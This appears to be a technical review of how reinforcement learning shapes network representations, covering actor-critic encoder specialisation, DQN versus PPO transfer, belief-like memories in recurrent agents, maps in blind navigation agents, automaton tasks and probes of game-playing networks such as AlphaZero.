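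Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several standard similarity measures between two networks equal the average agreement between their best linear readouts, taken over many possible variables. Similarity is therefore informative about decoding in general, but this average can be high even if the networks disagree about the one variable a researcher cares about.

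### An ideal code for the actor and one for the critic

In Garcin and colleagues' opening example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The types, number and order of parts differ between levels.

The actor's smallest sufficient code has two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic has to predict future reward. An agent that always decides correctly earns the same amount for each remaining part, so the critic's smallest sufficient code is the number of parts left.

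Suppose a line has ten parts, half of them defective, and each correct decision earns 1 while a mistake earns 0. With the actor's code, the agent earns all 10. The critic's code contains only the number of parts left, so an agent using it can't tell whether the current part is defective. Its best policy is to reject every part, which keeps the line running and earns 5 on average. The actor's code doesn't help the critic either, because the true value falls from 10 at the first part to 1 at the last, and the code shows only whether the current part is defective, not how many remain. A critic with only that code could do no better than predict 5.5 every time.

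Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared encoder generally can't be optimal for both value and policy learning. This conclusion depends on their definition of "optimal", which includes using as few distinct codes as possible. An encoder with 20 codes, one for each combination of a count and a decision, would be sufficient for both heads but would have more codes than either needs. The conflict becomes a practical problem when the encoder is too small to hold both variables or when the two losses interfere during training.

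The critic's code would not be enough for DQN, whose action-values must also support a choice between actions.

### Four measurements on Procgen

To test these ideas, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of one game. The researchers then estimated four kinds of mutual information in the trained encoders. $Z$ is the feature vector at one step, $Z'$ is the feature vector at the next step, $L$ is the identity of the level, $V$ is the return the agent went on to collect, and $A$ is the action between the two steps.

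The table shows how each quantity changed in PPO when the actor and critic had separate encoders instead of a shared one.

| Quantity | What it measures | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | how well the features identify the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | how well they predict the return | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | how well two consecutive vectors reveal the action between them | +23% | −48% |
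| $I(Z;Z')$ | how strongly consecutive vectors depend on each other | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes match the assembly line example. Whether one part on the line is defective does not predict whether the next one is, so the actor's consecutive codes are unrelated. The critic's count falls by one at each step, so each code almost determines the next. High counts occur only in levels with long lines, so the count also helps to identify the level. The actor's code could help a little too, if some levels have more defective parts than others.

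Garcin and colleagues found the same kind of specialisation with two other algorithms, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and DCPG. PPG alternates between ordinary policy updates and a phase that trains the actor's encoder to carry value information. DCPG is a variant of PPG with delayed value targets. Separate encoders also improved PPO's scores. Added capacity alone does not explain the improvement, because the separated network beat a shared one with four times as many parameters.

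However, the PPO comparison changed the number of training passes as well as the encoders. The shared network made three passes over each batch of data, while with separate encoders the actor made one and the critic nine. More passes give a network more opportunity to memorise individual levels, so this difference could explain part of the actor's 20 percent fall and the critic's 35 percent rise. Garcin and colleagues' PPG results support this possibility, since they attribute an increase in the actor's level information mainly to extra gradient updates. But they also report specialisation in simulated robot tasks where the actor and critic each made one pass, so the number of passes probably isn't the whole explanation.

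Other work suggests that the benefits of separation depend on the setting. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that off-policy training collapsed when the actor and critic losses both updated a shared transformer. Training was stable when the actor and critic had separate transformers, or when only the actor's loss updated the shared one. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), separate encoders sometimes improved scores only slightly unless the agent also collected data from many copies of the environment in parallel.

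### Why the actor's value information rose

The 37 percent rise in the actor's information about value is surprising, because separating the actor from the critic removes the critic's loss from the actor's training, the only part of PPO that trains the encoder to predict value.

After the actor and critic are separated, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantages, which depend on the critic's value estimates. Garcin and colleagues consider two ways this influence could increase the value information in the actor's representation. The advantages could lead the agent to visit situations where the screen is more informative about future reward, or they could train the actor's encoder to extract more of the value information on any given screen.

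To distinguish the two, they divided the information in the features by the information available in the observations, $O$:

$$C(Z;V) = \min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\ 1\right).$$

The encoder captured 89.3 percent of the observations' information about value when it was shared and 90.1 percent when it was separate, a difference well within the margin of error. This share would have risen if the encoder had become better at extracting value. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the observations themselves contained roughly 36 percent more information about value.

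Level information was different. The actor's share of it fell from 65.2 to 52.3 percent, but the amount available in the observations hardly changed, because the agent doesn't choose which level it plays. The actor's encoder was therefore extracting less of it.

A better policy could also produce more informative observations just by getting further in a game, without any special influence from the critic. But a result from Garcin and colleagues suggests this isn't the full explanation. When they gave the critic an extra objective that ties its features more closely to value, the observations usually became more informative about value, even though PPO's scores got worse.

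### How reliable the estimates are

All these figures depend on the nearest-neighbour estimator. Garcin and colleagues used three neighbours for each data point and samples of 4,096 steps, or about 20 steps per training level. They report broadly similar results with other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures, but that agreement does not rule out an error common to every version.

Such errors are likely here because a Procgen screen consists of 12,288 numbers. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, warn that traditional estimators, including nearest-neighbour ones, often fail beyond about ten dimensions. They add that bias is typically a more serious problem than random variation. The bias is usually downward. In the 40 benchmark tests described in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information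 in High Dimensions* (2023), the standard nearest-neighbour estimator was accurate in 17, too low in 23 and never too high.

Garcin and colleagues ran into this problem. Features can't contain more information about value than the observations they come from, but the estimates for features were sometimes higher because the estimate for the observations was too low. This is why the formula limits the share to 1. Underestimating $I(O;V)$ also inflates shares below that limit, so the true figures could be well under 90 percent.

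Comparisons between networks are more reliable than absolute values if the bias is about the same in each network. This is plausible for two actors with the same architecture but less certain for an actor and a critic, whose features may be spread out very differently. The 96 percent fall and the 324 percent rise are large and in the directions the theory predicts. The explanation for the 37 percent rise is less secure because it requires an accurate comparison of information in raw screens.

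### Extra objectives change the balance

Garcin and colleagues also added objectives to the actor's encoder. One of these, MICo, makes the distance between two feature vectors reflect the difference in value between their states. Adding it made the actor specialise more like the critic. In PPO, the actor extracted 84.7 percent of the available level information, up from 52.3 percent, and 87.5 percent of the available action information, down from 99.9 percent. MICo generally lowered scores.

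Training the actor to predict the environment's dynamics generally strengthened information about actions and reduced the other three quantities. PPO was a partial exception, since the actor's share of value information fell from 90.1 to 62.6 percent but its share of level information rose to 61.3 percent. Dynamics prediction improved scores in PPG and DCPG but not in PPO. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered versions of its observations, barely changed the four quantities but improved scores with all three algorithms.

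Level information matters because an actor that recognises its training levels can memorise what to do in each one. Garcin and colleagues give a bound on how much worse the agent can do, on average, across all possible levels than on its training levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's features, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is the width of the range that returns can fall in. With 200 levels and 2.5 nats of level information (about 3.6 bits), the gap can be at most 16 percent of that range.

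An actor can extract a lot of level information and still perform well. PPG's actor extracted 75.5 percent of the available level information, compared with 52.3 percent for PPO's, but PPG performed better. PPG also trains its actor to predict value, which seems unnecessary under the assembly-line argument and may encourage memorisation. Garcin and colleagues attribute PPG's success to its large batches, which combine data from 32 rounds of policy updates. Predicting value improved scores only when the batches were large and varied. The researchers suggest that the actor benefits from learning features that hold across levels, and that it matters less whether those features concern value, dynamics or something else.

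### Transfer between Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues tested whether the difference between DQN and PPO affects later learning. They trained each agent on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, then replaced the head and continued training on another game. They expected DQN to transfer better because a symmetry such as reflection can carry over to a new game, while a grouping by action may not.

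The table shows how pretraining changed the average final score, based on three runs per condition. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns.

| First game → second game | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | +0.75 | +0.53 | −0.40 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | +1.30 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| Breakout → Pong | +0.91 | +0.15 | −3.79 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | −5.89 | −1.39 | −4.17 |
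| Breakout → Space Invaders | +0.02 | unclear (published figures conflict) | −0.55 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | +0.90 | −1.50 | +1.10 |

With pretraining, DQN's score rose in five of six cases, while PPO's rose in only one. But four of DQN's five gains were smaller than the standard deviation of the scores without pretraining. The gains also seem to depend on stopping pretraining early. After 200 million steps of pretraining, with one run per condition, transfer was neutral or negative.

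Symmetry only partly explains the individual results. Breakout and Space Invaders have left-right symmetry, and Pong has top-bottom symmetry. Halvagal and colleagues point out that DQN's largest gain came in the move from Space Invaders to Breakout, where the symmetry matches, and its one large loss came in a move where the symmetry changed. However, the other three moves between different symmetries all produced small gains, and the move from Breakout to Space Invaders produced almost no gain even though the symmetry matches.

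In another test, DQN's performance was more stable than PPO's when the researchers rotated the agents' observations during training. Both results are correlational, since DQN and PPO differ in many ways besides how they group states. Halvagal and colleagues note that a causal test would train PPO with an added loss that makes it group equivalent states together, then check whether its transfer improves.

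### The same maze as text

In the last experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, a text description of a 15-node version of the maze and asked it to navigate to a goal from different starting points. They did not train it on the task. They recorded its activations at the end of the phrase that named the starting node, and measured similarity as before.

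Halvagal and colleagues described the maze in six formats and numbered the nodes at random so that the numbers were unrelated to the layout. In every format, nodes with the same best move had similar activations. Equivalent nodes were clearly grouped when the prompt drew the maze as an indented tree, less so when it listed the connections in order from the root, and not at all when the list was shuffled, although all three formats contained the same connections. The researchers counted only similarity in excess of that between nodes at the same depth, which rules out a simple effect of the indentation.

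The model's weights were the same throughout, so the prompt alone changed which grouping appeared. The experiment therefore doesn't show what value learning or policy learning does to a language model. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that training language models with policy-gradient methods could strengthen grouping by action and weaken other structure, but they did not compare a model before and after such training.

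## What policies with memory remember about their surroundings

The DQN and PPO agents saw their maze from above, so each observation contained everything they needed to choose a move. An agent with a narrower view has to act on things it can no longer see. Its task-sufficient representation must include whatever its later decisions depend on, so even a simple reward can require a detailed memory.

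### What a memory has to hold

In the T-Maze, a standard test, an agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether the treasure is up or down from the junction at the far end. Every square of the corridor looks the same, and the best move is always to the right. The signal doesn't affect any of these moves, but an agent that forgets it has to guess at the junction. For an agent with memory, a variable is therefore off-task only if neither the current decision nor any later one depends on it.

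A recurrent network updates its memory, or hidden state, at each step from the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation. The ideal version of this process is to update a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$, the belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s),$$

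where $T$ is the transition probability and $O$ is the probability of the observation in each state. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to be up or down, and a signal that is right 80 percent of the time points up. The belief in "up" rises to 0.8. If a second, independent signal agrees, it rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

An agent that knows its belief can discard its history and still act optimally. But the belief covers every variable in the environment, so it often contains more than the task requires.

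A T-Maze with a corridor 50 steps long has 51 positions and two possible layouts, which gives 102 states before the agent makes its final move. Knowing the exact state takes $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. To act well, the agent only has to remember one bit, the signal, because it can see when it has reached the junction. Predicting optimal action-values takes all 6.67 bits. The network must also track the agent's position, because with a discount factor of 0.98 the expected return rises by about 2 percent with each step towards the treasure.

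### Beliefs in networks that learn values

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much of the belief a network's memory contains. They trained recurrent versions of DQN with five types of recurrent layer. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, using a neural network that finds a lower bound on this information. In the T-Maze, they could compute the belief exactly because they knew the environment's rules.

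In the 50-step T-Maze, the networks' information about the belief rose during training along with the return. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the highest possible return. Acting requires only one bit, but it makes sense that the networks held far more, since they also had to predict values.

The pattern was similar in Mountain Hike, where an agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Positions are continuous, which makes the exact belief impractical to compute, so the researchers approximated it with a set of sampled states. In a harder version, where the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing, returns rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. These results are correlations, so they don't show that a better memory caused the better returns.

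Lambrechts and colleagues then added irrelevant variables that drifted at random. The agent received noisy observations of these variables, but they did not affect rewards or the rest of the environment. During training, networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) came to hold more information about relevant variables and less about irrelevant ones. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

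With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, however, the GRU's memory still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more irrelevant information to begin with. *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), a workshop version of the study, reports that, contrary to the downward trend, information about irrelevant variables did not fall in T-Maze networks with layers of bistable recurrent cells. These networks earned poor returns when there were four irrelevant variables.

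Training therefore moved most of these memories towards task-sufficiency but did not make them minimal. The experiments covered only value learning. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, but the T-Maze is a reason to doubt this, since a policy head needs the signal but not the position.

They also tested the trained networks on noisier behaviour, including fully random moves. Information about the belief still rose with training, though noisier behaviour lowered it. They attribute this robustness partly to exploration during training and partly to the fact that a Q-function usually requires more information than an optimal policy.

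Networks can develop belief-like memories even if they never choose an action. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained GRU networks to predict future reward in two simulated experiments based on work with mice. In both, a drink followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, but in one, the drink failed to arrive on 10 percent of trials, so the longer the delay, the more likely it was that no drink was coming.

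A linear readout of the trained networks explained 61 percent of the variance in the ideal beliefs in one experiment and 67 percent in the other, up from 38 and 41 percent before training. The networks were trained only to estimate value, a single number, whereas the belief had 25 components.

Larger networks had more belief-like representations but were not correspondingly better at predicting value. This suggests that the smaller networks had learned a simpler summary that was good enough for the task. Hennig and colleagues also found that some untrained networks supported accurate value estimates and partly resembled beliefs, but only trained networks had hidden states that also changed over time as beliefs do.

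### Memory without training

A recurrent network can store a lot of history even with random weights. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze their agents' recurrent units at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them.

In one test, an agent saw a one-bit cue and had to report it after a delay. Agents with frozen GRUs and agents with trained GRUs both succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps. With linear recurrent units (LRUs), the limit was 256 steps when frozen and 512 when trained. Across 18 memory tasks, agents with frozen LRUs scored 0.464 on average and those with trained LRUs scored 0.458. Agents with frozen GRUs earned 89 percent as much as those with trained GRUs.

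Also freezing the trainable layers after each recurrent unit lowered the LRU agents' average score from 0.464 to 0.392. In these agents, reward training mostly taught the network how to use a memory that was already there. Probes on an agent's memory therefore need an untrained baseline too. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at counting tasks, so an untrained memory has limits.

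### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, tested whether reward could produce a more elaborate representation, a map. They placed agents in simulated copies of real houses and gave them a destination such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". The agents had no camera or touch sensor and knew only how far they had moved and turned. Their memory was a three-layer LSTM, another standard recurrent network, which started afresh in each episode. The researchers trained them with a form of PPO, rewarding them for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

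In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9 percent. This measure divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route, and counts failures as zero. An agent from earlier work, which had a depth camera, reached the goal 94.0 percent of the time with an efficiency of 83.0 percent. A hand-written program that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it hits had an efficiency of only 46 percent, even with perfect advice about whether to turn left or right.

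Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded at this. Their performance improved as their memory grew longer, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

**Collisions.** The agents spent most of their time close to walls, so Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the agents could detect collisions. A linear probe on the hidden state identified collisions with 98 percent accuracy, and with 96 percent accuracy using only 10 of the 3,072 activations. They compared these results with random guessing, which is 50 percent accurate, but not with an untrained network. A collision is visible in the inputs as a forward step that produces an unusual movement, so the probe results don't show how much of this ability came from training.

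In the next experiment, a second agent started a route with the final memory of an agent that had already reached the goal on that route. The second agent had the same design as the first but was trained separately, with transplanted memories. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the first agent.

Part of this increase did not come from the memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the same path, were only about 13 points less efficient than those with a trained memory, which implies an efficiency of about 72 percent. One reason is that the test left out routes on which the first agent had failed, which by itself would raise the first agent's efficiency from 62.9 to about 66 percent.

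The 13-point difference is still strong evidence that training mattered, because the untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one for helping another agent find a better route. This was true even though a random network may preserve a cue for hundreds of steps.

The transplanted memory was equally useful for travelling from the goal back to the start. It also helped the second agent skip detours and sometimes cross areas that the first agent had never visited. A second agent whose position sensor was switched off could often complete routes of up to 5 metres using only the transplanted memory.

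Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, showing open and blocked space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5 percent using the memories of trained agents and 12.5 percent using those of untrained agents.

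The decoder was a nonlinear network that had learned what houses look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor. Some of the detail in these maps therefore came from the decoder, but what it had learned about houses in general can't explain the difference between trained and untrained memories.

The agent seems to remember detours less well than the rest of its route. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions from its memory, and the decoders made larger errors for positions on loops that took the agent out of its way and back again. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62 percent included at least one such loop.

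The results were inconclusive for agents with a depth camera. Trained memories scored slightly lower than untrained ones on overlap (40.1 against 42.9 percent), but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked space (61.8 against 53.1 percent). These agents may have stored a sparser map, or may not have needed a map because they could see the walls around them.

### Is the map part of the task?

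A blind agent in an unfamiliar house has to remember where it hit a wall, or it may keep trying the same blocked route. A task-sufficient memory therefore includes some record of nearby obstacles. The forgotten detours are consistent with this, since a dead end matters less once the agent has found a way around it.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same in every episode. These agents learned almost perfectly efficient routes and did not follow walls, but they failed every test in a new house. They could store the layout in their weights during training, so they had little need to work it out again in each episode.

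Other results suggest that the memory held more than the task required. When an agent reached its goal, its memory still contained enough information to guide a second agent along the route in either direction. The first agent needed almost none of this information by then, because its only remaining decision was to stop and its memory was about to be erased. The map had been useful during the journey, and training did not reward the agent for erasing it at the end.

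Several theoretical papers examine when an agent's memory must contain a model of its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must succeed in a family of environments without being told which one they are in. Anything such an agent knows about its current environment must be in its memory, as with the blind agents in new houses. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that if an agent is capable enough across a wide range of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its world. This holds even if the agent acts partly at random or can't see the full state.

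These theorems depend on the range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) analyses agents that bet on what they will observe after certain actions. To choose the right side of an even bet, an agent needs to know only whether an outcome is more likely than not, so it can treat probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 as the same. To choose correctly at several odds, it must distinguish these probabilities in memory. A single narrow reward can resemble the even bet, and then the theorems don't guarantee a full model.

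### Hidden machines with a known best score

In houses, it is hard to say exactly what the best memory would contain. Allchin instead used tasks simple enough that the hidden state and the highest possible reward can be calculated. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input symbol changes the state.

In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. In the mod 3 task, the symbols spell out a binary number, and the state is its remainder when divided by 3. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment picks it at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. Its reward is 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, such as "even", and 0 otherwise.

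The best possible score follows from working backwards. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $p$ the chance that the agent controls a step, and $\delta(q,a)$ the state that follows symbol $a$. Then

$$V(q,r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\, \text{mean}_a\, V(\delta(q,a), r-1).$$

For parity with $p = 0.5$, the agent controls the last step half the time and can then guarantee success. Otherwise it has a 50 percent chance of success, so the best possible success rate is 0.75. That rate is the same whether the count is even or odd before the last step, so no earlier action can improve it. Only the agent's action on the last step matters, but choosing it correctly depends on every symbol in the episode.

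Allchin trained GRU policies and divided their success rates by the best possible rate, so 1 is optimal. The table also gives the probe gap, which is a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the hidden state minus the accuracy of always predicting the most common state. Allchin credited each action with either the full final reward or that reward discounted by how much later it came.

| Training method | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod 3: reward | Mod 3: probe gap |
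|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play, no training | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

A2C is a simpler actor-critic method than PPO. With full credit, it did not learn to earn more than random play or to represent the state. PPO did better on both measures, though its results varied between runs. For comparison, networks that also trained directly on the true state had probe gaps of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod 3. These gaps are lower than a perfect probe would get on random play, partly because a skilled agent keeps the machine in favourable states, which makes guessing the most common state more accurate.

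When Allchin trained the same kind of GRU on labelled examples, it identified the state with 100 percent accuracy, even in episodes four times longer than those in training, so the network's design was not the obstacle.

The problem got worse as the number of states increased. The next table shows PPO's results on larger counters, including its probe gap as a share of the gap in networks trained directly on the state.

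| Counter | States | Reward | Share of reference probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 99% |
| Mod 5 | 5 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Mod 7 | 7 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Mod 9 | 9 | 0.75 | 55% |
| Mod 11 | 11 | 0.46 | 31% |

The decline is uneven, and each figure comes from only five runs. But at 11 states, training on the true state added 0.43 to the reward, so the missing information was useful for the task.

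### Missing the state or misusing it

An agent can earn a low reward because its network doesn't represent the state or because it acts badly despite representing it, and the reward alone doesn't show which. Allchin calls the first problem a perception gap and the second a planning gap.

One task used the checksum rule for EAN barcodes, which has 20 states. PPO fell 0.82 short of the best possible reward, and its probe gap was only 0.03, so this was a perception gap. In another task, the agent succeeded if the sequence ended in 1000. PPO earned 0.41 of the best possible reward, but its probe gap was 0.62. The network represented how much of the pattern was complete but still chose poor actions. Across the nine tasks where agents were clearly suboptimal, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

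A policy with a planning gap may still use the state. In a similar task that required the ending 101, Allchin edited the activations to change the state that the probe read. In three of five networks, these edits made the agent switch to the action that suited the new state more often than random edits did, in up to 47 percent of cases. In the other two, they had no more effect than random edits. In seven networks trained on extra prediction targets, the agent switched in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent after random edits.

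A small experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B shows that a policy can still encode the state after its performance collapses during training. Allchin trained the model with PPO on eight-step episodes of mod 7. Reward climbed close to the optimum in five of six runs, then collapsed below the level of random play in four of those five. In two collapsed copies, a linear probe at the end of the symbol sequence could still identify the state with about 80 percent accuracy, averaged equally over the states, compared with 14 to 20 percent for guessing.

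A probe scored 85 percent at the same point before training, so the model had not learned this information from reward. In this version of the task, a policy that remembers only the last four symbols can earn 96 percent of the optimal reward, so high reward would not have proved that the model tracked the full state.

### When reward taught the state

On the mod 3 task, A2C only needed more training. With five times as many updates, its reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, the same extra training had no effect. Parity has fewer states than mod 3, so the number of states can't explain the difference.

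Allchin found that a better warning sign is whether the machine is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one. Parity is an example, since a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them alone. Every past symbol continues to matter, so the agent has to keep a running count. "Mod 2" is not a permutation automaton, because whether a binary number is even depends only on its last digit, and the agent can forget the earlier ones.

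To test this idea, Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five PPO agents on each. A network failed the probe test if the probe's average recovery over the five runs was below 0.5.

| Type of automaton | Failed the probe test | Passed, but earned low reward | Passed and earned high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The result didn't depend much on the probe. A nonlinear probe gave the same total of 86, and a linear probe on states from random play gave 93. The test might have been unfair if it required distinctions that the agent didn't need, so Allchin merged any states that always had the same optimal value and the same optimal actions. None of the 153 classifications changed.

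Most networks that failed the probe test also did badly at the task. Their median reward was 0.48, and it reached 0.85 on only 2 of the 106 automata. PPO reached that level on 28 automata, and the networks passed the probe test on 26 of them. When these tasks required an agent to track a state, the networks that succeeded usually represented it.

One possible explanation is that random steps hide how early actions affect the final reward. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices don't respond to what has happened, an early action affects the result only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left and a 50 percent chance of controlling each one, the chance of controlling them all is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 percent.

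For permutation automata in which random symbols mix the states, Allchin proves that the average training signal for an action with $s$ steps left is at most

$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c + (1-c)\sigma\big)^s,$$

where $c$ is the chance of controlling a step, $|Q|$ is the number of states and $B$ limits the size of the policy's gradient. The factor $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. It is 0 for parity and about 0.81 for mod 5.

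The bound applies to a policy that hasn't yet learned to react to later symbols, so it describes the start of training and doesn't prove that learning is impossible. PPO made some progress on parity, and mod 3 is also a permutation automaton. In most of the 20 other automata on which networks failed the probe test, the effects of early actions did not fade in this way, so the explanation doesn't apply to them.

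The bound helps explain why some changes to a task make the state easier to learn. Adding an action that holds the mod 5 counter in place let agents stop at a good state. Average reward rose from 0.50 to 0.89, and the probe gap rose from 0.17 to 0.27. On parity and mod 3, a bonus at each step based on the value of the current state raised the probe gap to about the level reached by training directly on the state.

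Training a network to predict more doesn't necessarily help it learn the state. Allchin added a loss for predicting the current symbol on the parity and mod 3 tasks. This didn't help and sometimes lowered reward, which isn't surprising because the environment's symbols are random.

In mod 5, the agents then received an extra signal at each step that showed the true state with some probability and was otherwise noise. The table shows the results with and without a loss for predicting the signal when it was informative 10 percent of the time.

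| Mod 5 condition | Reward | Probe gap | Reward in long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, with prediction loss | 0.50 | 0.14 | – |
| 10% informative, no prediction loss | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 10% informative, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations. The prediction loss raised the probe gap to the level reached by training directly on the state, and it helped most in episodes of 65 to 128 steps, longer than any in training.

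More informative observations helped these agents represent the state, but giving navigation agents a camera did not produce clearer maps. The difference may be due to when the information arrives. Seeing the counter occasionally helps only if the agent remembers its value and updates it with each new symbol. A camera shows a wall when the agent has to avoid it, so the agent has less need to store the wall's position.

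## Rich features from narrow rewards, and the effect of varied training

When trained on reward, Allchin's small networks often failed to learn whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. In much harder games, however, probes have read dozens or even hundreds of variables from trained networks, perhaps just because winning those games requires making many distinctions. But these networks learned from more than the final result, so they are imperfect tests of what a narrow reward can produce.

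### What the game-playing networks learned from

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent sees the game from its own viewpoint, and the map varies from game to game.

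An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game, and it learned nothing when its only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The successful agents earned rewards for 13 types of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. An evolutionary process set the value of each event in a population of 30 agents. Weaker agents periodically copied the networks and reward values of stronger ones, sometimes with small random changes. Winning therefore determined which reward values were copied, but each network was trained on the event rewards. The agents also had two auxiliary tasks, predicting rewards and controlling changes in the pixels on screen.

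AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs a predicted result, $v$, and a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$. Before each move in training, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations and produces its own, usually better, move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training then minimises

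$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^T \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the final result and the last term penalises large weights. The result is the only outside judgement of how well the program played, but the search turns it into a detailed target for every position.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained in the same way on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells. Each player tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board.

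The last example is cache, a version of hide-and-seek in which one agent hides an object in a simulated home and another looks for it. The hider wins only if the seeker fails. Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* that reinforcement learning alone could not train a good image encoder for this game, because its gradients were too noisy. So they also trained the encoder to predict the next image from the current image and action, and to identify which action had turned one image into another.

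### What the probes could read

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of a Capture the Flag game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They fitted linear probes to the agent's recurrent state using 4.5 million game situations, and kept whole episodes together when they split the data.

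Each probe's score was its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case where the answer is yes than to one where it is no. Guessing gives 50 percent. For whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the AUC was 91 percent for the full agent and 70 percent for a simpler agent trained by self-play. Both agents were trained, so the difference doesn't show how much training added.

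Features about the agent's own base became decodable first, then those about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later those about tagging and the teammate's situation. Some features also became concentrated in single units. For example, one unit was active only when the teammate held the flag.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used positions from 100,000 human games to probe each of the network's 20 main blocks at many stages of training. The concepts they probed for included the components of the evaluation function in the chess program Stockfish 8, and 116 others that they wrote themselves. The probes were linear, with a penalty that pushed most of their weights to zero. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

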